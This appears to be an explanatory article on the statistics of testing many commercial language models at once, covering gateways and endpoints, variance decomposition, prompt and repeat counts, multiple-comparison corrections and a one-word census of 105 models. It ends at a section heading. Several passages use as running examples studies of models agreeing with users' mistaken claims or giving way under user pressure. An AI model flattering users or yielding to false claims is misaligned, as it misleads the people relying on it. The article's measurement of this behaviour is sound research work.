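# Testing many commercial language models at once: choosing the models, sizing the sample and dealing with versions that change

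## What is compared when many commercial models are tested together

A commercial language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and that a company runs on its own computers and sells by the request. Customers' software sends it messages and receives its replies over the internet, through an API (application programming interface). Dozens of companies sell models this way, so one researcher can put the same questions to all of them and compare the replies. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 45 models the same 20 small choices, such as whether to rent or buy a home and whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Studies of this type cost Parikh a median of three cents per model.

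A study's fleet is the full set of models it tests with the same prompts. Some researchers report that one named model in a fleet agrees with its users more than another does, while others report that language models in general have become less agreeable. The tables of answers behind these two claims can look identical, but the second claim needs much more support.

### From the prompt to the answer

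A model's developer is the company or group that trained it. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute each reply. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access themselves. Others publish them, so any firm with suitable machines can act as a host, running the model and charging for its use. A provider is any developer or host that sells access through an API. An endpoint is one model as one provider serves it at one address. Many testers send their requests through a gateway, a service that connects to many providers through one interface.

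A gateway spares the tester from writing separate code for every company, but it leaves some uncertainty about which provider answers a request. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how one large gateway chooses. The gateway compares a model's providers on cost, speed and reliability, gives each a share of the traffic, and picks one at random for each request in proportion to those shares, which can shift within minutes. A provider may also run several endpoints for the same model. DeepInfra, for instance, offers Google's Gemma 4 31B at an "FP8" endpoint, which stores the model's numbers in eight bits each, and at a separate "turbo" endpoint. Two requests under the same model name, sent a minute apart, can therefore run on different companies' machines and at different numerical precision. To rule this out, a tester has to name one endpoint and switch off the fallback to others.

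The tester fully controls the text of the prompt but only partly controls the settings sent with it. One of these settings, temperature, controls how random the choice of each next word is. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request that sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or a later Opus model returns an error. If the same request goes to Opus 4.7 through the gateway OpenRouter, OpenRouter ignores the temperature without warning and returns an answer. If the tester leaves temperature out, OpenRouter does too, and each provider applies its own default. This is why Parikh writes of a "requested" temperature of 1.0. Anthropic now also notes that setting temperature to 0, a common way of trying to get repeatable answers, never guaranteed identical outputs.

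Reasoning is harder still to hold constant. Many current models produce intermediate reasoning before the visible answer, and a setting controls how much. OpenAI rejects requests to turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so a test that includes any of them cannot run every model without reasoning. Leaving every model at its default does not make the conditions equal either, because OpenAI's defaults differ from model to model, and a request that omits the setting runs without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5.

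The provider controls everything else, including the weights behind the name, any hidden instructions placed ahead of the prompt, the filters, the internal routing and the hardware. Anthropic ships Claude Opus 5 with classifiers that screen for misuse in cybersecurity, and a customer can choose to have another model answer the requests that the classifiers refuse. With that option on, results labelled "Opus 5" may include answers from Opus 4.8. The provider can also point some model names, called aliases, to newer models. A snapshot, by contrast, is an identifier that the provider says will always refer to the same model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page, the alias `gpt-5.5` currently points to the snapshot `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`.

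### Why two answers differ

Suppose the tester turns each answer into a number, for example its length in words. A simple additive model treats that number as a sum:

*Y* = *μ* + *F* + *M* + *P* + *I* + *D* + *E*

*Y* is the score of one answer, and *μ* (mu) is the average over the whole study. The other terms are departures from that average:

- *F* belongs to the family, the models from one developer that share a product line and usually much of their training.
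- *M* is the individual model's departure from its family.
- *P* belongs to the prompt, since some questions draw longer answers from every model.
- *I* is the interaction of model with prompt: how far this model's typical answer to this prompt lies from what *F*, *M* and *P* together predict.
- *D* belongs to the date on which the tester sent the request.
- *E* is the variation between repeats, the several answers that the tester collects from the same model to the same prompt.

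Take three invented models. A1 and A2 come from developer A and B1 comes from developer B. Each answers two prompts twice on the same day, with these lengths in words:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 42, 46 | 55, 57 | 50 |
| A2 | 43, 49 | 61, 63 | 54 |
| B1 | 58, 62 | 88, 96 | 76 |
| Prompt average | 50 | 70 | 60 |

B1's second answer to prompt 2 was 96 words long. The average across all models and prompts is 60 words. B1's answers average 16 words more than that, and answers to prompt 2 average 10 more, which together give 86. B1's two answers to prompt 2 average 92 words, so the interaction between model and prompt adds 6. The remaining 4 words are the difference between this answer and the average of the two.

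This design cannot separate some of the terms. Developer B has only one model in the fleet, so the 16 words could be a habit of B's whole family or specific to B1. Developer A has two models, which allows a rough split: the family's mean is 8 words below the average, and A1 and A2 fall 2 words on either side of the family's mean. All the answers come from one day, so any effect of the date is included in *μ*. If the tester had collected only one answer per cell, they could not have separated the interaction from the variation between repeats. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks where language models act as judges, uses three runs per cell for this reason. Its sum also includes terms for the judges, which any study needs when a model does the scoring.

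Measured interactions can be large. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts. Systematic differences between providers made up 33.4% of the variation, and residual variation between pairs of model and text made up another 32.2%. The second figure mixes interaction with repeat noise, because the breakdown has no separate term for repeats. Parikh found that adding "right?" to the end of a question raised agreement by up to 32 percentage points in some models and lowered it by up to 32 in others, so an average across all the models would describe few of them well.

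Models can also differ by developer. Parikh also tested 38 models in scenes where a user pressed them to give way, and used 17 coded behaviours to record how each one held firm or gave in. Six of the 17 behaviours varied by developer in a way that release date did not explain. Google's models, for example, cited their own nature or rules at three times the rate of the panel. The test date also matters. OpenRouter ignored its reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the setting on to them. A tester who ran the same script in May and again in July would have given these models different instructions.

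### Describing the models tested, or commercial models at large

A hospital choosing between three products wants to know about those three, but a researcher who writes that "commercial models" flatter their users is also making a claim about models nobody tested. The additive model shows why these two aims require different data.

The hospital can compare A1 with B1 more precisely by adding prompts and repeats, but adding a fourth model to the fleet would not help. B1's answers are longer than A1's by 16 words on prompt 1 and by 36 on prompt 2, so the average gap of 26 depends heavily on which two prompts the tester picked. Fifty prompts would give a much more reliable estimate. More repeats would make the result for each model on each prompt steadier, but they would not reduce the effect of the choice of prompts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit on a coding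 benchmark, where the intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in scores that lies between problems rather than between runs of the same problem) ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Running the same problems again cannot average out that part of the variation.

Suppose the aim is to estimate the average answer length of commercial models in general, and that ten thousand further prompts left the three models' averages at 50, 54 and 76 words. The standard deviation of these averages, the usual measure of spread, is 14 words. Its square is the between-model variance, which measures how much models' true average behaviour differs once sampling noise is gone. Even if the three models were independent random draws from all commercial models, the standard 95% confidence interval for the general average would run from about 25 to 95 words. Thirty independent models with the same spread would narrow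 it to roughly 55 to 65 words. Extra prompts cannot narrow the interval this way, however many are added, because they don't change the between-model variance.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction for studies that use a model as a measuring tool. Collecting more data within one design reduces the noise from items, wordings and repeats, but the noise from the choice of model shrinks only across designs that use other models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, gives a formula for deciding whether an audit needs more repeats or more models. However, its variance estimates come from a simpler analysis that treats each pairing of model and prompt as one unit, so they cannot show how much of the variation comes from the models.

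A large volume of data can hide how few models were tested. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 258,097 questionnaire responses and weighted the repeats so that each model counted once, which gives an effective sample of 25. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on memory tasks. Model identity accounted for 49% of the variance in recognition accuracy and 4% in ratings of relatedness, but the study treats these shares as indicative only because it tested so few models, and it limits its conclusions about hallucination to those six. This caution is justified because an estimate of between-model variance from six models rests on five independent differences, however many answers are collected.

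A third model from developer A would improve the estimate for A's family but add little information about the missing developers, so a general claim needs more developers as well as more models. It also needs a justification for how the fleet was selected. Most fleets are availability samples, made up of whatever models happened to be on sale, but the confidence interval above assumed random draws. The formula still gives an interval for an availability sample, but that interval doesn't account for bias in which models were on sale.

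### Three kinds of coverage

Coverage is how much of the intended range of models, prompts and dates a study has data for. A study can cover one of the three well and the others badly. Coverage of models depends on which developers, sizes and price levels the study tests, out of those its claim is about. Coverage of the model-by-prompt table is the share of its cells that hold an answer. Coverage of dates depends on when the tester collected the answers, and whether they did so once or repeatedly.

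The second kind was the main concern of HELM, the best-known early attempt to test many models under the same conditions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, 2022) chose 16 core scenarios, each a task in a particular domain and language, such as answering questions about news, and looked up which models had already been tested on them. On average, a model had results for 17.9% of the scenarios, or about three of the 16, and some scenarios had no results at all. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. Where two models did share a dataset, the test conditions often differed, and changing only the details of the prompt could move a model's accuracy on the same scenario from 30% to 80%.

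Liang and colleagues then ran 30 models from 12 organisations themselves, using the same prompts for every model, and raised the figure to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models account for the missing 4%. The work took 17.4 million queries, 38,001 US dollars in API fees and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open models.

HELM's table of results was nearly full, but it did not cover the full range of models. It had no results for PaLM or Gopher, two large closed models that Liang and colleagues expected to be quite accurate. It also soon went out of date, because it appeared in November 2022, just before ChatGPT. The Stanford group renamed this first benchmark HELM Classic and released a cheaper successor, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). *HELM Lite* used one random choice of worked examples per scenario, where HELM Classic had used three. It also stopped measuring calibration,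 the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, because many newer APIs no longer provided the probabilities. The headline score became the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, so adding or removing competitors can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same.

Separate leaderboards followed, including Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) and *HELM Arabic* (2025). HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers maintain the code, and the old leaderboards stay online but will receive no new evaluations. Parts of the software may break as providers change their APIs or retire models.

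### What "cross-architecture" usually means

Some fleet studies describe their results as holding across architectures. A model's architecture is the design of its computation. For example, a dense model uses all its weights to produce each word, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a selected part of them. Developers of closed models generally do not publish these designs. Liang and colleagues noted in 2022 that outsiders knew very little about how some of the models in HELM, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-002, had been built.

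Testers who cannot see how the models in a fleet are designed can sort them only by developer and product name, so in practice "architecture" comes to mean those. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* explicitly uses an "architecture" variable to record which of the six models gave the answer. Two such models may well differ in design, but they also differ in training data, later tuning, hidden instructions and filters, and all of these enter *F* and *M* together. Contreras lists dense and mixture-of-experts models in the fleet, along with some that combine the standard Transformer design with a newer one called Mamba, but they come from different developers with different training. Isolating the effect of design would require models that differ in nothing else, so it is an experiment for people who train models. When a study of commercial models reports that an effect holds across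 architectures, it is safer to conclude only that the effect holds across the families tested.

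## How many prompts and repeats each model needs

However many models are tested, the reliability of a comparison between two of them depends on how many answers each one gave. Before testing, the tester has to choose how many different prompts to write and how many times to send each prompt to each model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts the standard formulas for this choice to language models.

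Suppose a tester wants to know how often models agree with a user's mistaken claim. An answer scores 1 if the model agrees and 0 if it doesn't. Models A and B both agree about half the time, and the tester wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between them. These figures are invented but are close to what one large study measured on right-or-wrong tests.

### The error in one model's average

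The standard error of a mean is the typical distance between the average the tester gets and the average that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. With one answer per prompt it is

SE = √(Var(s) / n)

where *s* is the score on a prompt, Var(*s*) is the variance of the scores and *n* is the number of prompts. For yes-or-no scores the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate of the behaviour, so it is 0.25 when *p* is one half. With 816 prompts the standard error is 1.75 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.4 points, to either side.

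The variance has two parts. The first, Var(*x*), is the variance between prompts, where *x* is the model's true rate on one prompt, the share of the time it would agree if the tester kept asking. That rate might be 90% for one claim and 10% for another. The second part, *σ*² (sigma squared), is the average variance between repeats of the same prompt. In the example, Var(*x*) is 0.13 and *σ*² is 0.12. If the tester sends each prompt *K* times and averages the answers, the second part falls to *σ*²/*K* but the first stays the same, so eight repeats lower the variance per prompt only from 0.25 to 0.145. A tester who sends 100 prompts eight times each and counts them as 800 prompts will report a standard error that is too small.

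### Two models on the same prompts

If A and B answer different prompts, the variances of their averages add up, which gives 0.50 per prompt. If they answer the same prompts, the tester can subtract B's score from A's on each one and average the differences. A plausible-sounding claim draws agreement from both models, and the subtraction removes this shared effect, the term *P* in the additive model. The remaining variance between prompts is

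ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two models' true rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. *ω*² (omega squared) is the variance, across prompts, of the true difference between the models, so it comes from the interaction between model and prompt. If the covariance is 0.12 (a correlation of 0.92), *ω*² is 0.02. Adding the repeat noise of both models gives 0.26, about half the figure when the two models get different prompts.

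A fleet study gets this gain with no extra work, because every model already answers the same prompts. Pairing also makes repeats more useful, since repeats reduce the noise that remains after pairing. With eight repeats, the variance per prompt falls to 0.05 for a paired comparison but only to 0.29 for an unpaired one.

### From a difference to a sample size

Miller's formula for the number of prompts is

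n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Its symbols have these meanings:

- *n* is the number of independent prompts.
- *δ* (delta) is the difference the tester wants to be able to detect, here 0.05.
- *α* (alpha) is the accepted chance of reporting a difference when there is none. At 5%, z_α/2 is 1.96, the number of standard errors by which a result must differ from zero to count as significant.
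- *β* (beta) is the accepted chance of missing a true difference of size *δ*. Power is 1 − *β*, and 80% power makes z_β 0.84.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' repeat variances, here 0.12 each, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of repeats.

The two *z* values add up to 2.80, so the formula chooses *n* to make a true 5-point difference equal to 2.80 standard errors. The result needs 1.96 standard errors to reach the threshold, and the other 0.84 ensures that it falls below it by chance in only one study out of five. Squaring the sum gives 7.85, so with one repeat *n* is 7.85 × 0.26 / 0.0025, or about 816. More repeats change *n* as follows.

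| Repeats per prompt | Variance per prompt | Prompts needed | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 816 | 816 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 440 | 880 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 251 | 1,004 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 157 | 1,256 |

Going from one repeat to eight cuts the number of prompts needed by four fifths but raises the total number of answers by half. More repeats can't bring the requirement below 63 prompts, because they don't reduce *ω*².

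A tester who pays only for API calls should therefore write more prompts and send each one once. But good prompts also take time to write and check. If a new prompt costs c times as much as sending it once to every model, the cheapest number of repeats is √(c(σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω²). In the example, (σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω² is 12, so the best number is three to four repeats when c is 1 and about eleven when c is 10.

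All of this depends on *ω*², which the tester has to estimate from a pilot or from earlier data. If the correlation between the two models' rates were 0.5 instead of 0.92, *ω*² would be 0.13, and with eight repeats the tester would need 502 prompts instead of 157. Miller's worked example uses the wrong value of *ω*². It takes *ω*² = 1/9 and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions, but it describes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives *ω*² = 1/12 and about 727 questions. The error doesn't affect the general formula.

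### Prompts that resemble each other

The formula counts independent prompts, but testers often write prompts in groups, such as one mistaken claim in four wordings. A model that gives way to one wording will probably give way to the others. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts *i* and *j* in the same group. When scores within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In a paired comparison, the differences between the models' scores replace the scores themselves. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the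 ratio was 1.10.

In the running example, suppose the true difference between A and B is the same for all four wordings of a claim. Sending four wordings once each then gives as much information about that difference as sending one wording four times. The tester needs 251 groups, or 1,004 prompts, instead of 816.

A common measure of the loss is the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the factor by which the variance of the average grows. Here *m* is the number of prompts per group and *ρ* (rho) is the intraclass correlation, in this case the share of the variance that lies between groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such predictions against real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school maths problem from a template. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of 100 problems from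 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates.

A pilot on 15 other questions gave *ρ* = 0.74, so the shorthand formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.77. On the held-out questions, it grew by a factor of 3.52. The prediction was too low because the draws from many templates included much of a limited pool, so their scores varied less than the formula assumes. A fuller formula that accounts for the pool's size predicted 3.49.

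Clustered methods need a fair number of groups. Qiu computed 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, and with ten templates these intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, intervals based on two repositories contained the true score 53% of the time. When *ρ* came from a pilot or from earlier models' results, intervals for average scores contained the true score close to 95% of the time. A tester whose prompts cover only five or six topics would do better to take *ρ* from one of those sources than to estimate it from the topics.

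### Which noise is largest in practice

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts of the variance across more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, the noise between repeats usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from repeats. Wang also found that the paired variance with one answer per question is close to *p*(1 − *p*) on most tests, where *p* is the models' score. For models that score 50%, this gives 0.25, compared with 0.26 in the running example.

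According to Wang, two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the tester uses one answer per problem from each model and does not pair the models' results by problem. Either pairing the results or averaging over many repeats lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and *ω*² may well be larger for behaviour. In Parikh's study, adding "right?" made some models agree more and others less. Such differences increase *ω*², and more repeats would not reduce them.

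Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for repeats. Wang compared two temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from repeats at 0.8 and from questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Miller explains that lowering the temperature can move variation from the repeats to the prompts, where averaging over repeats can't reduce it. For example, a model that agrees with a claim 60% of the time at its normal temperature may agree every time at zero. Lowering the temperature also means testing a setting that customers may not use.

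Repeats hardly matter in Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, which is consistent with Wang's result because Messing estimates one model's average and Wang estimates the difference between two models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Messing found that differences between questions on the same subject made up 72.2% of the variance of the average score. Spending the budget on three repeats of each question left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending it on new questions first. In the running example, eight repeats reduce the variance per prompt by 42% for one model's average and by 81% for a paired difference.

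Messing found a more serious problem in studies that use a language model to score the answers. In data on safety and on political ideology, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and of prompt wording were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the proper intervals were roughly two to three times as wide. One of the data sets came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, which also paid Messing's salary for the work. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance there. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

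Scoring more material does not shrink this error. Messing had three language models judge matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and treated the average across all three judges and five prompt wordings as the true value. With 100 matches, ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the true value reasonably often. With 2,000 matches they contained it only 78% of the time, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals around the average for that one judge and wording.

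In a study that compares many models, a judge who is equally harsh on all of them does little harm, because the harshness cancels when the tester subtracts one model's score from another's. A preference for one developer's style still biases the comparison, and Messing acknowledges that the decomposition has no term for it.

### Forty models make 780 comparisons

A fleet of 40 models contains 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If all 40 behaved identically, testing every pair at the 5% level would still report about 39 differences. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of reporting any false difference in the table below 5% by dividing *α* by the number of tests. Here *α* becomes 0.000064 and z_α/2 rises from 1.96 to 4.00, which multiplies the number of prompts by 2.98. With one repeat, each model now needs 2,435 prompts, and the fleet has to produce about 97,000 answers instead of 33,000.

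Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were alike. Holm's method then compares the smallest p-value with *α*/780, the next with *α*/779 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to nine models' published MMLU scores, using *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons. The nine models form 36 pairs, eight of which are adjacent in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps were not significant after correction, even though MMLU has 14,042 questions. The three gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and by the ordinary formula for two proportions, each would have been significant at the 5% level without correction. Chandrahas had only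 overall scores and could not pair the models' answers to each question. A paired test might have found a significant difference in some of the three pairs.

A less strict aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the differences reported. In the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the tester sorts the 780 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/780. The tester then reports that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value. The threshold therefore depends on how many real differences there are. If 300 pairs are significant, the threshold is about 0.019, and the tester should expect up to 15 to be false. The original guarantee assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of pairs that share a model are not.

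A tester can also plan fewer comparisons. Comparing 39 models with one reference model takes 39 tests, and the Bonferroni correction for 39 tests roughly doubles the number of prompts. The table below applies the same formula to each of these plans.

| Plan | Threshold for p | Prompts, one repeat | Prompts, eight repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | 0.05 | 816 | 157 |
| All pairs, false discovery rate, 300 significant | 0.019 | 1,053 | 203 |
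| 39 models against one reference, Bonferroni | 0.0013 | 1,716 | 330 |
| All 780 pairs, Bonferroni | 0.000064 | 2,435 | 468 |

Partial pooling changes the estimates rather than the thresholds. A hierarchical model treats the true rates of the 40 language models as draws from one distribution and estimates that distribution together with the individual rates. This moves each language model's estimate towards the fleet average, and the noisier its own data are, the further it moves. In the simplest case, the language model's own average gets the weight *τ*²/(*τ*² + SE²) and the fleet average gets the rest. Here *τ* (tau) is the standard deviation of the true rates across language models.

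Suppose the fleet averages 50%, *τ* is 5 points, and one model scores 60% with a standard error of 4 points. The weight on the model's own score is 25/41, or 0.61, so the pooled estimate is 56%. With a standard error of 2 points, it would be 59%. The highest score among 40 models is likely to be partly due to luck, and pooling removes the amount of luck expected on average.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built a framework of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute and described it in *HiBayES*. It nests repeats within prompts, prompts within subdomains and subdomains within domains, with several language models tested on the same tasks. Because a single statistical model estimates all the quantities together, Luettgau and colleagues consider a separate correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary. They also recommend the method for small data sets, including those with fewer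 than 20 results per evaluation. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used the same approach to combine results from many test conditions and check whether ending runs of 2,000 trials early would have changed the conclusions.

Unlike Bonferroni, pooling relies on the assumption that the language models are exchangeable before the data arrive. If ten of the 40 come from one developer, the statistical model needs a level for families, or it will pull the estimates for those ten towards an average that may not suit them. Pooling also doesn't guarantee a fixed limit on false findings.

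The decision rule that Luettgau and colleagues propose has a weakness too. For each model, they compute the narrowest range that holds 95% of the probability for its true score. They conclude that two models differ if the ranges do not overlap, and that the models perform equally if one range lies wholly inside the other. But a model with only ten answers has a very wide range, which can easily contain another model's narrow one, so the tester may conclude that the two perform equally when there is too little data on the first. It is safer to compute the probability distribution of the difference between the scores and to call two models equivalent only when nearly all of it lies within a margin fixed in advance, such as 2 points.

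### Rare behaviours and small samples

The normal approximation behind these formulas is unreliable when a behaviour almost never occurs. If a tester sees no cases in 300 trials, the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero.

If 300 trials produce no cases, true rates up to about 1% remain plausible. With a true rate *p*, the probability of no cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. For *n* trials with no cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. A tester needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

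The calculation assumes independent trials. If the 300 trials are 30 prompts sent ten times each, and the behaviour depends on the prompt, the tester has effectively seen only 30 independent trials without the behaviour. The share of such prompts that would trigger it could then be as high as 9.5%.

Pooling results across a fleet needs similar care. If none of 40 models shows the behaviour in 300 trials each, the upper bound on the fleet's average rate, from 12,000 trials, is 0.025%. The average would also be 0.025% if one model had a rate of 1% and the other 39 had a rate of zero, so the pooled figure does not rule out one bad model. The upper bound that holds for all 40 models at once with 95% confidence is 2.2% per model.

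The normal approximation also fails in small samples when the behaviour is common. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested it by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), whose title refers to the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation. They drew true success rates at random, generated test results for 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data, also contained it too rarely.

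Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives to the ordinary formula for the interval around a single model's rate. One is the Wilson interval, whose centre is shifted towards one half and which always stays between 0% and 100%. The other is a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all rates are equally likely. For one case in 20 trials, the ordinary formula gives −5% to 15%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval is 1% to 24%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is also valid but tends to be wider than necessary.

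For groups of related questions, and for paired comparisons, only Bayesian methods kept the right coverage at small sample sizes in these simulations. The simulations somewhat favoured those methods by drawing the true rates from the same distribution that they assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the ordinary ones. Even *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a package built on non-Bayesian methods, concedes that one of its recommendations for intervals is evidence for the Bayesian approach.

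The type of interval makes almost no difference with the running example's 816 prompts. It matters for a study like Parikh's, with 20 choices per model, and for any larger study that breaks its results down by topic.

### Measuring how much a model varies

Some studies ask how consistent a model is, which means estimating a variance instead of an average, and this takes far more repeats. Suppose the score is a number such as answer length, and that repeats of one prompt follow a normal distribution. If *S* is the standard deviation of *K* repeats, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from

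S × √((K − 1)/χ²_upper) to S × √((K − 1)/χ²_lower)

where the two *χ*² (chi-square) values cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-square distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. For three repeats these values are 7.38 and 0.051, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured one. Eight repeats narrow the range to between 0.66 and 2.0 times. To know one prompt's standard deviation to within about 10%, a tester needs around 200 repeats.

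Three repeats can also hide inconsistency in yes-or-no answers. If a model agrees with a claim 20% of the time, there is a 52% chance that all three repeats will give the same answer and the tester will record the model as perfectly consistent.

Pooling over prompts gives a more precise estimate of a model's typical standard deviation. Fifty prompts with three repeats each provide 100 degrees of freedom, which narrows the interval to between 0.88 and 1.16 times the estimate. This is enough to report that model A is more variable on average than model B, if the gap is large. Each prompt's own standard deviation is still estimated from only three answers, so pooling doesn't show which prompts produce the variation, and a ranking of prompts by consistency would be mostly noise.

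The same arithmetic limits how precisely the spread between models can be estimated. With 40 independent models, the between-model standard deviation is known only to within 0.82 to 1.28 times its estimate, and models from the same developer are not independent.

A pilot with few repeats also leads testers to overestimate *ω*², the quantity that the power calculation needs most. The natural estimate is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' average scores. This is too high because each average still contains some repeat noise. With three repeats, the estimate in the running example would be 0.02 + 0.24/3 = 0.10, five times the true *ω*². A tester planning for eight repeats would then write 408 prompts when 157 would be enough.

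Adding prompts does not reduce this bias, because it is present in every prompt. Wang drew five answers per MATH500 question and found that the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. To correct the bias, the tester estimates each model's repeat variance with a divisor of *K* − 1, adds the two variances, divides the sum by *K* and subtracts the result from the uncorrected estimate. This requires at least two repeats per prompt, so the pilot should repeat prompts even if the main study will send each one only once.

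## A census of 105 models through one gateway

A tester can also spend the budget on more models and take only a few answers from each. Parikh (2026) did this in *The One-Word Census* with 105 models from more than twenty developers. For the third version of the study, from October 2026, Parikh sent each model 96 short prompts, eight times each, through the gateway OpenRouter. Every prompt except "Pick a word" names a category and asks for one word, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only."

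Many answers to each prompt are acceptable, so the study can measure how often models choose the same one. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers about trees, while 31% of US undergraduates named oak first in a survey from around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that the two studies share. The comparison is rough, because the students listed as many examples as they could while each model gave a single word.

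Parikh adopted the one-word rule after a failed pilot, which let the models answer freely and measured how much their texts differed. Baidu's Ernie 4.5 looked like the most unusual model, but only because it wrote at length and used a lot of formatting. When restricted to one word, it was among the five most conventional of the 44 models then being tested. The rule also allows scoring by exact match, without a judge model. The one-word rule did not create the agreement between models. When Parikh dropped the instruction in ten categories, oak appeared in 93% of the free answers, compared with 92% of the one-word answers. The census measures only which word a model picks in English, not its tone, style or behaviour over a longer conversation.

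### Who is in the fleet

The fleet had 44 models in July 2026 and gained another 61 by early October. Sorting the published scorecard by model name gives these groups:

| Group | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6.1 Sol, two open-weight models |
| Anthropic | 15 | Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Google | 11 | eight Gemini models, three open-weight Gemma models |
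| Chinese developers | 28 | nine Qwen, five DeepSeek, three Kimi, three GLM |
| Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia | 18 | Llama, Grok, Mixtral, Nemotron |
| Community- and persona-tuned | 6 | Hermes, WizardLM-2, MythoMax |
| Business and search products | 6 | Granite, Command A, Palmyra, Sonar |
| Others | 3 | Phi-4, two Inkling models |

Parikh acknowledges that this is an availability sample, so the census's percentages describe only the models on this list. A developer's weight in the sample depends on how many models it sells through the gateway, not on how many people use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together supply 44 of the 105. Parikh expects that weighting by usage would give the major developers more influence and sharpen the contrasts in the results, but the study has no usage weights.

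New models join the roster and old ones stay on it. The main benefit is that it preserves a record of models that are no longer available. Three of the first 44 had left the market by the autumn, and nobody can now send them a new prompt through the gateway. The drawbacks are that the entries differ in age and amount of data, and that the roster becomes even more weighted towards the developers that release most often.

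### From 80,640 planned answers to 78,348

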